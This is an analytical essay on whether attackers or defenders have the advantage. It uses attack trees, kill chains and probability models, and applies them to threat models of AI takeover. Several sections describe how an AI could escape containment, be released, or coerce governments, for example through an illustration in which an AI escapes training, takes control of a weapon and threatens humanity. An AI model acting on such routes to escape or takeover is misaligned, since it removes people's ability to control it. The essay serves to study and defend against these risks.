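# One open route or many stages: whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, and what that means for AI takeover

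## Two pictures of attack and defence, and how they fit together

Security specialists have long disagreed about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Some argue that attackers have it because they need only one way in. Others argue that a serious attack takes many steps, and a defender can defeat it by stopping any one of them. The same disagreement now appears in the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), where the imagined attacker is an AI system trying to take control away from people.

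The best-known statement of the attacker's advantage comes from the Irish Republican Army (IRA), the armed group then fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland. Early on 12 October 1984, it bombed the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and her cabinet were staying for their party's annual conference. The explosion killed five people and destroyed Thatcher's bathroom, but left her unhurt. The Journal's *30 years ago tonight, the IRA tried to murder Margaret Thatcher* (2014) recounts that the IRA claimed responsibility later that morning and added a threat: "we only have to be lucky once; you will have to be lucky always".

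In computer security, the maxim is usually that an attacker needs only one vulnerability, while the defender has the much costlier job of dealing with all of them. Security writers call this the defender's dilemma. *Addressing Both Sides of the Cybersecurity Equation*, from the US Department of Defense information centre CSIAC, gives it as a reason why attackers have the upper hand, and adds that they also choose the time and place.

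The standard reply comes from Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), three analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, they described a network intrusion as a kill chain, a series of stages that the intruder has to complete in order. A defender who blocks any one stage stops that attack, and they concluded that intruders have "no inherent advantage". The security specialist Richard Bejtlich had already made a similar point about detection in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009), where he observed that a defender needs to notice only one sign of the intruder to start a response. His "intruder's dilemma", also called the attacker's dilemma, is that an attacker must get through every stage without being caught once.

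### Why the choice matters for AI takeover

From here on, "AI takeover" means an outcome in which AI systems gain control over humanity's most important decisions against human wishes, and humans cannot reverse it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes three things that people treat as one: AI systems holding illegitimate power over people, leaving people unable to build decent lives, and taking over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales calls the loss of those decisions "disenfranchisement", which is the closest of the three to takeover as defined here. Bales also sets aside the case of a group of humans who seize power with the help of AI, because the AI systems are not the ones taking over.

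Much of the argument about AI takeover relies on stories. In one that Bales sketches, AI systems become more capable than people in many fields, businesses and armies put them in charge of a great deal, and the systems then coordinate to take the rest. A sceptic can reject a weak step in this story, such as the claim that the systems would coordinate. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, regard this as the natural reaction to any account of how AI destroys humanity, since every such account looks speculative taken alone. Whether the sceptic's reply should reassure anyone depends on which picture is right. If a takeover could happen in many separate ways, a successful rebuttal rules out only one of them. It rules out all of them if every story depends on the step that the sceptic attacked.

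The literature often describes this difference with the words "disjunctive" and "conjunctive". An outcome is disjunctive if any one of several things is enough to bring it about (A or B or C), and conjunctive if it requires all of them (A and B and C). *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, EA Forum, points out that a conjunctive disaster can be no more likely than its least likely condition, while a disjunctive disaster can be no less likely than its most likely cause. The entry's conjunctive example is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's analysis of power-seeking AI, in which six conditions must all hold before catastrophe follows. Its disjunctive example is the view of the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) put the chance of ruin from artificial general intelligence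 within our lifetimes above 90%, arguing that most of the possible outcomes are ruinous and only a narrow course avoids them.

The value of an imperfect safeguard also depends on which picture applies. A safety measure that works half of the time does little if the attacker can go round it, but its protection compounds with that of other measures if the attacker has to get past them all. Cappelen and colleagues describe the risk from AI in the second way, using a "Swiss cheese" model with four imperfect layers of protection. Science may never produce extremely powerful AI; humanity may ban it; its goals may turn out to be harmless; or people may reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. Humanity survives if any one layer holds. If each layer failed half of the time, and the failures were independent, all four would fail together only about 6% of the time. That result depends heavily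 on the failures being independent and on the figure of one half. Cappelen and colleagues think each layer faces its own serious challenge, and they conclude that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence in the layers to rule out a significant risk.

The Swiss cheese model also shows that a conjunctive outcome need not be unlikely, and that much depends on which outcome one asks about. In the model, destruction is conjunctive because all four layers must fail, so survival is disjunctive, since it takes only one layer to hold. For Soares, survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. Assessing the claim that "AI risk is disjunctive" therefore requires knowing what the alternatives are and whether each of them is itself a long chain.

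### Attack trees

Real attacks usually have both structures at once, and security engineers have a standard diagram that shows how they combine. *Attack Trees*, by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999), introduced many readers to this diagram with the example of an attacker who wants to open a safe. The goal goes at the top, and below it are four alternatives: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it is easy to open later. These are "or" branches, because any one of them is enough. Learning the combination splits further into finding it written down and getting it from the owner. One way to get it from the owner is to eavesdrop, which has an "and" branch because the attacker has to listen in on a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination during it.

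Once the tree exists, an analyst can write a value at the end of each branch and work upwards. If the values are costs, an "or" costs as much as its cheapest option, and an "and" costs the sum of its parts. Schneier's illustrative figures show the defender's dilemma, since making one attack more expensive helps only until another becomes the cheapest. The cheapest attack on the safe that needs no special equipment is to bribe somebody who knows the combination, at $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, so that a successful bribe costs $80,000, the cost of the attack rises only to $60,000, because the attacker hires thugs instead.

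A formal version of these diagrams shows how general the combination is. In *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022) define an "or" node as one that succeeds if at least one of its children succeeds, and an "and" node as one that succeeds only if all of them do. A sequential "and" also requires the children to succeed in a fixed order. In one example, a thief who wants somebody's PIN code can either steal the notebook in which the victim wrote it down, or intercept the victim's transactions and exploit weak encryption to read them. Each of these two options is a minimal attack, meaning that it would fail if the thief dropped any action from it.

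An analyst can rewrite any tree of plain "or" and "and" nodes as such a list of minimal attacks. The list is an "or" whose items are "ands". Each item is a route, a complete way for the attacker to reach the goal, and each action the route requires is a stage. The defender's dilemma describes the whole list, and the attacker's dilemma describes any single route on it. A kill chain is one route with its stages in order. The defender has to interrupt every route, but can do so at any stage. In the PIN example, the victim has to secure the notebook and prevent either the interception or the code-breaking.

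People who quote the maxim often consider only part of this structure. *Five Lies & a Truth*, a presentation on the defender's dilemma, argues that the maxim concerns only the initial point of entry, which is a small part of what attackers and defenders do. An intruder may have hundreds of ways into a company's network and still face the same few tasks once inside. The opposite mistake is to follow one chain in detail, find it improbable, and forget how many others there are.

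Risk analysts have drawn AI catastrophe in the same way. They used a fault tree, the older engineering diagram on which attack trees are modelled, with the same "and" and "or" connections. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, consider an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence and then causes a global disaster. Six conditions must all be in place:

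- Such an AI is possible.
- Somebody builds the starting version.
- Containment fails.
- The designers fail to make its goals safe.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

This is the conjunctive part of the tree. The model allows alternatives lower down, since a project could build the starting version in several ways. The first three conditions concern whether an AI gains the ability to dominate humanity, and the last three concern what it does with that ability. Someone worried about takeover itself, and not only about the catastrophe that might follow, would therefore count the conditions differently. Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities to the conditions because they judged many of the quantities too uncertain.

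### Putting numbers on the tree

Two formulas turn the diagram into a probability. Let p₁, p₂ and so on stand for the attacker's chance of getting through each stage of a route. The chance of completing a route with k stages is the product

R = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Now let there be n routes, with chances R₁ to Rₙ. To find the chance that at least one succeeds, it is easiest to work out the chance that all of them fail and subtract it from 1:

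P = 1 − (1 − R₁) × (1 − R₂) × … × (1 − Rₙ)

Suppose an attack route has seven stages, the number in the Lockheed Martin kill chain, and the attacker has a 70% chance of passing each one, a figure chosen purely for illustration. The attacker's dilemma is that all seven stages must succeed, so the whole route works only about 8% of the time (0.7 multiplied by itself seven times is 0.082). Now suppose the attacker tries ten such routes, independent of one another. The defender has to stop all ten, which is the defender's dilemma. Each route fails about 92% of the time, but all ten fail together only about 42% of the time, so the attacker's overall chance is about 58%, even though each route is as hard as before.

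Better defences can reverse the result again. If the defenders cut the attacker's chance at each stage from 70% to 50%, a single route succeeds less than 1% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is about 8%. This holds even though each defence is still weak, failing half the time.

| Attacker's chance at each stage | One route of seven stages | Ten routes, all tried | A hundred routes, all tried |
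|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 70% | 8% | 58% | over 99% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 8% | 54% |
| 30% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |

As long as the chances in the table are small, the overall probability is roughly the number of routes times the chance of success on one route, so ten times as many routes means about ten times the risk. The chance at each stage is raised to the power of the number of stages, seven in this example, so a modest change in it has a large effect. An attacker with a 50% chance at each stage needs nearly ninety routes to reach even odds, while one with a 70% chance needs about eight.

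In the same example, with every stage at 70%, rebutting one takeover story so completely that its route is closed lowers the attacker's total chance of success from 58% to 54%. Closing five of the ten routes lowers it to 35%. Defenders could lower it to 34% without closing any route, by halving the attacker's chance at just one stage of each. But if each route needs its own countermeasure, ten half-effective measures may take more resources than five perfect ones.

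### What the calculation assumes

Everyone in the debate accepts this arithmetic, but they disagree about the assumptions behind it, and changing any one of those assumptions can change the answer a lot.

The calculation assumes independence twice. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of attack trees and related diagrams, notes that costs and times are easy to compute on a tree, but probabilities need extra assumptions, for instance that all the basic steps are independent. Within a route, multiplying seven 70% chances together assumes that success at one stage doesn't change the chance of success at the next. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, similarly criticise some simple models of cyber risk for treating variables as independent or only weakly related when the later stages of an attack depend on the earlier ones. In the extreme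 case, an attacker able to pass one stage can pass all seven, and the route succeeds 70% of the time instead of 8%.

Dependence between routes helps the defender. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give the example of a pickpocket who can succeed through skill or luck but has to walk next to the victim either way. A defender who guards that shared stage guards both routes. If the ten routes in the example overlapped so much that they always succeeded or failed together, the attacker's overall chance of success would fall from 58% to the 8% of a single route. The effect of correlation therefore depends on whether it is between stages of the same route or between different routes, and one has to specify which.

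The figure of 58% also assumes that the attacker tries every route. The survey describes two models of an attacker, both due to the researcher Ronald Yager. One attacker tries the available actions until something works, which is unrealistic in most situations. The other tries only the most promising action. In the ten-route example, the persistent attacker has a 58% chance and the selective one 8%, against identical defences. Extra tries also usually take more resources. In *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023), an attacker who attempts a second option when one would do raises both the cost of the attack and the chance of reaching the goal. CS 161's *Security Principles*, from a computer security course at the University of California, Berkeley, nonetheless teaches the pessimistic case, in which an attacker whose method works one time in a million will try it a million times. The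 second formula gives such an attacker about a 63% chance of success, since it applies to repeated tries at one route as well as to separate routes.

That way of counting leaves out what happens to an attacker who fails. In the formal trees of Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, adding steps to a successful attack never spoils it. This assumption is reasonable for a burglar with several keys, but much less so for a conspirator. After the Brighton bombing, investigators traced Patrick Magee, who had planted the bomb, through a fingerprint on a hotel registration card, and police arrested him the following summer with the rest of an IRA unit. Some models do include such losses. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* describes how Buldas and colleagues began in 2006 to weigh an attacker's gains against the costs of the attack, the chance of getting caught and the likely penalty. An attacker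 who reasons this way may decide against a feasible route.

The example also keeps the attacker's skill fixed. Schneier insisted that an attack tree is of little use without knowing who the attacker is, because attackers differ in skill, access, money and tolerance for risk. This matters more than usual for AI, because the attacker may improve from one year to the next. A general gain in ability would raise its chances at many stages of many routes at once. If an AI system's chance of passing each stage rose from 50% to 70%, its overall chance of success in the ten-route case would rise from 8% to 58%, even if every safeguard stayed in place.

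Finally, the formulas cover only the routes and stages that the analyst has put on the tree. Missing a route makes the estimate of the attacker's chance of success too low, and missing a stage makes it too high. Schneier admitted that there is always a chance of having forgotten an attack. Jackson and colleagues regard this as a main reason why the nuclear industry's methods transfer badly to AI. Those methods rely on engineers being able to identify most of the ways a system might fail in advance, which is a fair assumption for a reactor with well-understood parts but a poor one for general-purpose AI systems in open-ended settings.

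## The view that one unguarded route is enough

*Core Collapse* (2026), a paper from the Cloud Security Alliance, which publishes security guidance, explains the defender's dilemma by comparing the two sides' tasks. Attackers can choose where to search for a way in, but defenders must cover everything they inherit, including every machine, account and supplier that could lead an intruder to something valuable.

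### Why defenders have to cover everything

The Alliance calculates the chance of a breach with the formula for routes and stages given above. In its example, a hundred paths lead to an objective, each path has three layers of defence, and the attacker has a 10% chance of bypassing each layer. Any one path has a one in a thousand chance of working, but the chance that at least one of the hundred works is about 9.5%.

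In a second example, an attacker who wants data that a company keeps in the cloud can choose between two routes. The direct one is to exploit the database, cross a segmented network and defeat the encryption. On the Alliance's illustrative odds, this succeeds once in ten billion tries (the paper prints one in a billion, an error that doesn't affect the argument). The other is to send a developer a fraudulent email, get past the protection on the developer's computer and use the passwords saved in the browser, which works about once in 2,200 tries. Practically all of the company's risk comes from the route through the developer, so spending more on protecting the database would barely reduce it.

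Defenders set priorities, and the Alliance agrees that they must, but low-priority systems stay on the network. A forgotten storage folder may give an attacker access to the accounts that open everything else, and attackers choose among the systems that received the least attention. Most organisations also add new systems faster than they add security staff, so each system gets less protection. A typical business application relies on hundreds of software components that other people maintain, and an attacker who corrupts one popular component can reach thousands of organisations at once.

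Attackers also act faster than defenders. The Alliance estimates that attackers begin to exploit a newly disclosed critical flaw within a week, while a data centre needs about 60 days on average to test, approve and install the fix. The Alliance expects AI to widen this gap at first. An attacker with AI tools can study thousands of targets about as closely as it once studied one, and people with little skill can run competent attacks, so every defender faces more attempts.

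The attacker's advantage depends on organisations adding paths faster than they add layers, which the formula alone does not establish. If the defender in the first example added a fourth layer to every path, as weak as the other three, the chance of a breach would fall from 9.5% to about 1%. The Alliance bases its claim that paths grow faster on practitioners' experience, and describes its numbers as illustrations, not measurements. It also expects the advantage to be temporary, because defenders can delete paths, for example by cutting unnecessary connections between systems.

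### Many ways for an AI to gain power

The corresponding claim about AI is that the ways to lose control are too numerous to block one at a time. The researcher Kaj Sotala, in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, a series of blog posts from 2016, was answering critics who said that stories of AI takeover need a whole series of events to occur. Sotala replied that several pathways could each be sufficient, and that "they all need to be dealt with". One post lists four ways in which AI systems could gain a decisive advantage over humanity:

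- **Hardware overhang.** Computers become powerful enough for general intelligence before anyone knows how to program it. When somebody finds out how, there is already enough cheap hardware to run thousands or millions of AIs.
- **Speed explosion.** AI systems design faster hardware, run on it, and design the next generation sooner.
- **Intelligence explosion.** An AI designs a more intelligent AI, which designs a still more intelligent one.
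- **Gradual shift.** Organisations hand over one task after another because machines do them more cheaply or better, until AI systems run large parts of society.

The gradual shift is the closest to a complete route to takeover. By the end of it, AI systems make many of the important decisions, and takeover requires only that people can't take those decisions back. The other three are ways for an AI to become very capable, but it would still have to escape human control and use its abilities successfully. Sotala points out that one of these can also help cause another, since spare hardware could help start a speed explosion.

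They are therefore better understood as alternatives within one stage. More alternatives make that stage easier to pass, but they can't raise the overall chance of success above the chance of passing all the remaining stages. If there were three other stages, each with an independent 50% chance of being passed, the overall chance couldn't exceed 12.5%, however many ways there were of gaining power. Sotala presented the list as covering only one component of the risk and planned to cover others in later posts.

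Sotala's later work describes the route in more detail. An AI might not need to escape, because its owners could release it for profit, for criminal purposes, on ethical grounds, out of trust or out of desperation. It might also remain formally confined while nobody dared to overrule its advice. It would not have to surpass people at everything, since an exceptional ability to manipulate people, hack computers or make biological weapons might be enough. Each scenario combines one option from each of several lists.

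This is a better argument, but the number of combinations makes the defender's task look harder than it is. Four ways of gaining power and five reasons for release make twenty scenarios, and a rule that reliably prevented release would prevent all twenty. Some of Sotala's scenarios also end in catastrophe without takeover, so there are fewer ways for AI to take control permanently than to cause a catastrophe. In one, many weak AI systems rebel because each fears that a stronger rival will act first, and they do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

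Defenders do face a difficulty that counting routes leaves out, because some countermeasures conflict with each other. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on possible AI disasters, gives the example of restricting advanced models to governments and trusted companies. This may help against some dangers, but it makes a concentration of power more likely. Distributing the models widely has the opposite problem.

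### Many things that have to go right

Soares reached the same conclusion by listing about fifteen conditions for humanity to survive. Some concern the wider world. There must be a way to use AI to prevent disaster, a leading developer must adopt it and have enough time, and governments must not get in the way. Others are technical, such as noticing every lethal problem early enough to solve it, often before there is an advanced system to study. The rest concern the developer, whose managers must be able to tell real solutions from false ones under pressure and whose staff must not leak the technology.

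If fifteen independent conditions each had an 85% chance of holding, all of them would hold only about 9% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show how a list of fairly likely conditions can produce a chance of ruin as high as the one Soares gives.

The obvious objection is that the conditions are not independent. If all fifteen held or failed together, the chance of survival in the example would be 85%, not 9%. Soares accepts that they are correlated, chiefly through humanity's general competence. Adding more conditions therefore can't push the chance of survival below the chance that people are much more competent than Soares thinks. Soares considers that unlikely, and cites the US government's handling of COVID-19, including its ban on private testing. So the pessimism comes mostly from a low opinion of institutions, and the length of the list matters less than it first appears.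 Someone with a higher opinion of them could accept every condition and still put the risk far lower. Soares also grants that some conditions can substitute for others, since a good enough technical solution might make up for poor management.

The commenter titotal noticed a different gap. Soares's list covers how the world might end up with an AI that has harmful goals, but it omits the premise that such an AI would defeat humanity, along with the stages between having a hostile AI and losing control to it.

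### Routes that nobody foresaw

Rob Bensinger, who had helped to edit Soares's post, replied that humans would be easy to beat. He argued that human brains did not evolve to do science and that the average person can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head in under a second. His main example was the board game Go. Only a year passed between the first win by a program against a professional and the last win by a professional against the best program. The program AlphaGo Zero then took about three days of playing against itself to surpass what people had learned about the game in 2,500 years.

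The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research group known for its pessimism about AI. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) similarly argues that any one of several advantages an AI could have, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough for it to quickly outperform people in science and engineering.

If an AI would be that much more capable, there is a strong argument that people can't protect themselves by ruling out takeover stories. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can't predict which moves will decide the game, but can be confident of losing. Preparing for ten particular attacks would hardly help, because the grandmaster would find another. Similarly, a sceptic who refuted every proposed takeover story would still have shown little about an opponent that can think of others, because the attack tree would be missing its most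 important branches.

Computer security offers some evidence that such branches exist. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. Both flaws had been there for anyone to find before this more capable searcher found them.

The comparison with games is weaker. Bensinger called AlphaGo Zero's success a strong hint, but not proof, that human intelligence is just as poor in other areas. Go players start with nearly equal positions and see the whole board, and a program can play as many practice games as its designers like. An AI that wanted to take over would start with far fewer resources than humanity, would have to act on incomplete information, and could not practice the takeover itself. Even a chess grandmaster can lose to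 a decent amateur after giving up enough pieces at the start. How far the argument applies therefore depends on the gap in ability and on what each side starts with.

Defenders may also be able to predict part of a route without predicting the rest. Nobody can list every way an AI might gain influence, but it will need computers to run on. And the argument assumes that humanity faces the AI without comparable help, but people might have other AI systems helping them.

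### When winning in one domain is enough

A 2025 argument called the "single domain theorem" deals with that last possibility. It grants that people have powerful AI systems that reliably do what their users intend, and that they use them for defence. It holds that the entire defence still fails if an attacker can win in even one domain where winning is enough for takeover. This is because defences in different domains may block different routes, and good computer security does nothing to stop a virus that infects people. Defensive AI systems would also have to obey the law, which hostile ones could ignore.

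The theorem's proponents estimated who has the advantage in each of six domains, and described the estimates as speculative:

| Domain | Who has the advantage now | What could decide it later |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Attackers, strongly | Whether detection and countermeasures can keep up with new pathogens |
| Computer security | Attackers, moderately | Whether automatic patching and formally verified software can spread widely |
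| Information at scale | Unclear, perhaps attackers | Whether AI can expose false material as fast as it produces it |
| Persuading individuals | Unclear | Whether AI advisers can recognise manipulation |
| Physical defence | Depends on the situation | Speed of response, and the invention of new weapons |
| Economic positions | Uncertain | Whether defensive AI systems occupy them first |

The theorem is nearly true by definition, because it assumes a domain in which victory is enough for takeover and concludes that an attacker who wins there takes over. The hard part is showing that such a domain exists and that winning in it takes only a few stages. The estimates don't help much with this, because they concern how easy it is to attack in each domain, not how much a successful attack would achieve.

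The view that attackers have the advantage has independent support in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found this and expected AI to increase the advantage. One possible reason, from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), is that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker one. But an AI that killed people by releasing a pathogen would not yet control anything. It would still have to keep its power supply and computers running without the people who maintain them, or use the threat of another release to make governments obey. These further stages lie mostly outside biology.

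The proponents' illustration has the same difficulty. In it, an AI escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to do it again unless humanity obeys. They call this a relatively short sequence, but it has at least five stages, counting gaining control of the weapon and governments' decision to give in, and it requires hacking, persuasion and coercion. If each stage independently had a 50% chance of success, the plan would work about 3% of the time. With a 90% chance at each stage, it would work 59% of the time. The theorem is therefore worrying mainly if the AI is so capable that it rarely fails at anything, which the argument about unforeseen routes was supposed to establish.

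### Whether defenders can find the holes first

All these arguments suppose that an attacker who keeps looking will find a gap. But a system may have only so many gaps, and defenders can look for them too. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides put more effort into the search. Their model counts zero days, which are software flaws that the attacker has discovered and the defender has not. Suppose a system has N flaws, and that one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. If the attacker spends A units and the defender D, neither more than N, the attacker can expect this many zero days:

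Z = A × (N − D) / N

The attacker finds A flaws, and the defender has missed a fraction (N − D)/N of them. Equal increases in effort on both sides favour the attacker at first and the defender later. In a system with ten flaws, the attacker expects 0.9 zero days if each side puts in one unit of effort, 2.5 at five units each, and 0.9 again at nine. At ten units each, the attacker expects none, because the defender has found every flaw.

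When both sides put in little effort, they tend to find different flaws, so the attacker can use the ones the defender missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this gap exploitation. As the defender's search nears completeness, the attacker increasingly finds flaws the defender already knows about, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call defensive saturation. They find the same pattern in ground invasions. Before the Second World War, France fortified part of its eastern border but not its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and the successful German plan exploited the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better with twice the resources on both sides.

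The model answers the defender's dilemma, but only if the defender gets very close to saturation. If a system has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 99% of them, the same formula still gives the attacker about ten zero days, and one may be enough to get in. The model also assumes that nobody introduces new flaws during the search. The Cloud Security Alliance models the effect of new flaws and finds that exposure settles at the rate at which new exploitable flaws appear divided by the rate at which defenders fix them. Exposure can become low, but it never reaches zero while new flaws keep appearing.

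Another assumption, that attackers and defenders find the same flaws only by chance, may be too favourable to attackers. If both use similar automated tools, they will probably find more of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this would help the defender.

The result also depends on defenders investing enough. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which examines organisations that are slow to adopt new security technology, argues that many companies may not, which would leave them on the early part of the curve, where attackers have the advantage. Garfinkel and Dafoe themselves doubt that the pattern applies to missile defence, and it is unclear what it would mean to find and close every gap in people's resistance to persuasion.

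### What Project Glasswing shows so far

Since April 2026, Anthropic has been running something close to a test of the model. Its Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws before attackers had similar tools. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, the partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic AI model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations.

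These results support Garfinkel and Dafoe's expectation that defenders can use automation to find many flaws. But their model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, and in practice somebody still has to fix it. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. By May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic was short of people too. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) gives the number of candidate flaws in October as over 29,000, of which its reviewers had checked about 6,000.

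The gap has since grown. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, compared two versions of Anthropic's public ledger. Between early September and early November, total findings rose by nearly 12,000, to 37,966, while fixes rose by 15, to 217.

That comparison probably makes the project look worse than it is. Most of the 37,966 findings were still unchecked, and nobody could fix a flaw before hearing about it. The ledger also seems to miss many fixes. Garrity (2026) pointed out in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that in September it showed 202 while Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later count of 629 patched out of 5,087 flaws in open-source projects, or about 12%, which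 still leaves most of them open. Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that outsiders can't resolve questions like these because Anthropic withholds the details.

The quality of the reports is also in dispute. External reviewers confirmed 94% of the candidates they checked, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). But the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports and rated six others as minor. VulnCheck reports that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. It could equally be a sign that the effort worked, since its purpose was to find flaws before attackers used them.

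Organizations fix flaws much faster when they find them in their own code. Anthropic says businesses using another of its models on their own software patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The company has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The Cloud Security Alliance expects this division to last, with software producers that can test and release updates quickly benefiting most from AI. Volunteer maintainers often can't keep up with the reports, and companies running old software they didn't write mostly learn sooner about problems they can't repair.

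Defenders can avoid some of this work by removing code instead of repairing it. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic used Claude on 25 open-source projects to reduce their attack surface, the parts of a program an attacker can reach. The researcher Halvar Flake called this "the one thing that reliably works". Removing an unnecessary feature also removes its undiscovered flaws, including any that a more capable attacker would have found first.

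## The view that an attacker must get through every stage

Searching for flaws doesn't help against an intruder who has found one that the defender missed. Hutchins and colleagues wanted a defence that would still work against such an intruder. They worked for a company that makes military aircraft and missiles, and faced well-funded groups that spent years trying to steal secrets. Patches and antivirus software often failed against these groups, which could afford exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) for flaws nobody else knew about.

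### The seven phases

The term "kill chain" comes from the US military, whose doctrine divides its own attacks into six steps: find a target, fix its location, track it, choose a weapon, engage the target and assess the result. The military calls this a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole attack. Analysts later applied the idea to an enemy's roadside bombs, following each attack from the bombers' funding to the explosion and looking for places to intervene. Hutchins and colleagues then did the same for network intrusions, which they divided into seven phases. The examples here imagine an intruder who wants a company's aircraft designs.

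| Phase | What the intruder does | One possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Finds engineers' email addresses on a conference website | Study who visits the company's own website |
| Weaponization | Hides a harmful program in an ordinary-looking PDF | Use network sensors that recognise the hiding method |
| Delivery | Emails the PDF to the engineers | Train employees to report suspicious emails |
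| Exploitation | Uses a flaw in the PDF reader to run the hidden program | Patch the reader |
| Installation | Leaves a backdoor on the computer for later access | Run antivirus software |
| Command and control | Sends the backdoor instructions from a server | Block the connection with a firewall |
| Actions on objectives | Copies the designs and sends them out | Set up a decoy system to mislead the intruder |

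These defences come from a table in the paper that lists the phases down the side and six kinds of action across the top: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. When a backdoor tries to contact its server, for example, a sensor can detect the connection, a firewall can deny it, and a prevention system can disrupt it. A "tarpit" can slow it down, and a false address can send it somewhere harmless. A security team can fill in such a table with the tools it owns, and the blank cells show the gaps in its defences.

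The paper's table has many blanks. It lists five defences against command and control, but only two each against reconnaissance and weaponization, and none under "destroy". Intruders do most of their early work on their own computers or on public websites, where the defender can't watch them. In the earlier example, an attacker with a 70% chance at each of seven stages completed the route about 8% of the time. If the defender can do nothing about the first two stages, the attacker faces only five obstacles and succeeds about 17% of the time.

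### A new exploit with an old backdoor

Hutchins and colleagues illustrated the method with three emails sent to Lockheed Martin employees in March 2009. The first went to five people and appeared to come from a real employee of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Opening the attached PDF would have triggered an exploit for a flaw that Adobe had announced but not yet patched. The exploit would have unlocked a hidden installer, which would have put a backdoor on the computer while the reader looked at a harmless form.

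The company's security team caught the email and analyzed the attachment to see what the later phases would have been. They recorded every detail that might identify the intruder again, such as the method of hiding the installer and the address of the server the backdoor would contact. They also discovered that the harmless form was an exact copy of one on the institute's website, so they knew where the intruder had been doing research. The second email arrived the next day, and the third almost three weeks later.

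| | 3 March | 4 March | 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Committee nominations | Missile defence conference | Celebrities without makeup |
| Sender | First address | Same | New |
| Internet address behind the email | First address | New | Same as 4 March |
| Exploit | Known flaw in Adobe software | Same | Unknown flaw in PowerPoint |
| Encryption of the installer | First method and key | Same | Same method, new key |
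| Installer and backdoor | First version | Same | Same |
| Server | First address | Same | Same |

The third email would have defeated any defence that relied on patching, because it used a flaw in PowerPoint that Microsoft didn't know about and didn't patch until 12 May, seven weeks later. But the intruder had changed only part of the route, so the team recognised the rest and stopped the attack on delivery, without needing to know about the flaw. A perfect exploit helps an attacker less than it seems. In the seven-stage example, raising the attacker's chance at one stage from 70% to 100% raises the chance of completing the route from 8% to only 12%.

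Hutchins and colleagues argued that intruders have no inherent advantage because building new tools for every attempt costs too much. An intruder who keeps trying has to reuse some tools, and the defender can learn to recognise them. The usual formula for repeated attempts assumes that each one has the same chance of success, but here the chance falls as the defender learns. That holds only if the defender adds countermeasures faster than the intruder changes methods.

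The case study can't show how often defenders manage that, because Hutchins and colleagues chose a campaign that their own team had stopped, and an intrusion that nobody noticed could not have appeared in the paper. AI may also weaken the argument about cost. If it makes new backdoors and servers cheap enough to create for every attempt, intruders will have much less reason to reuse them.

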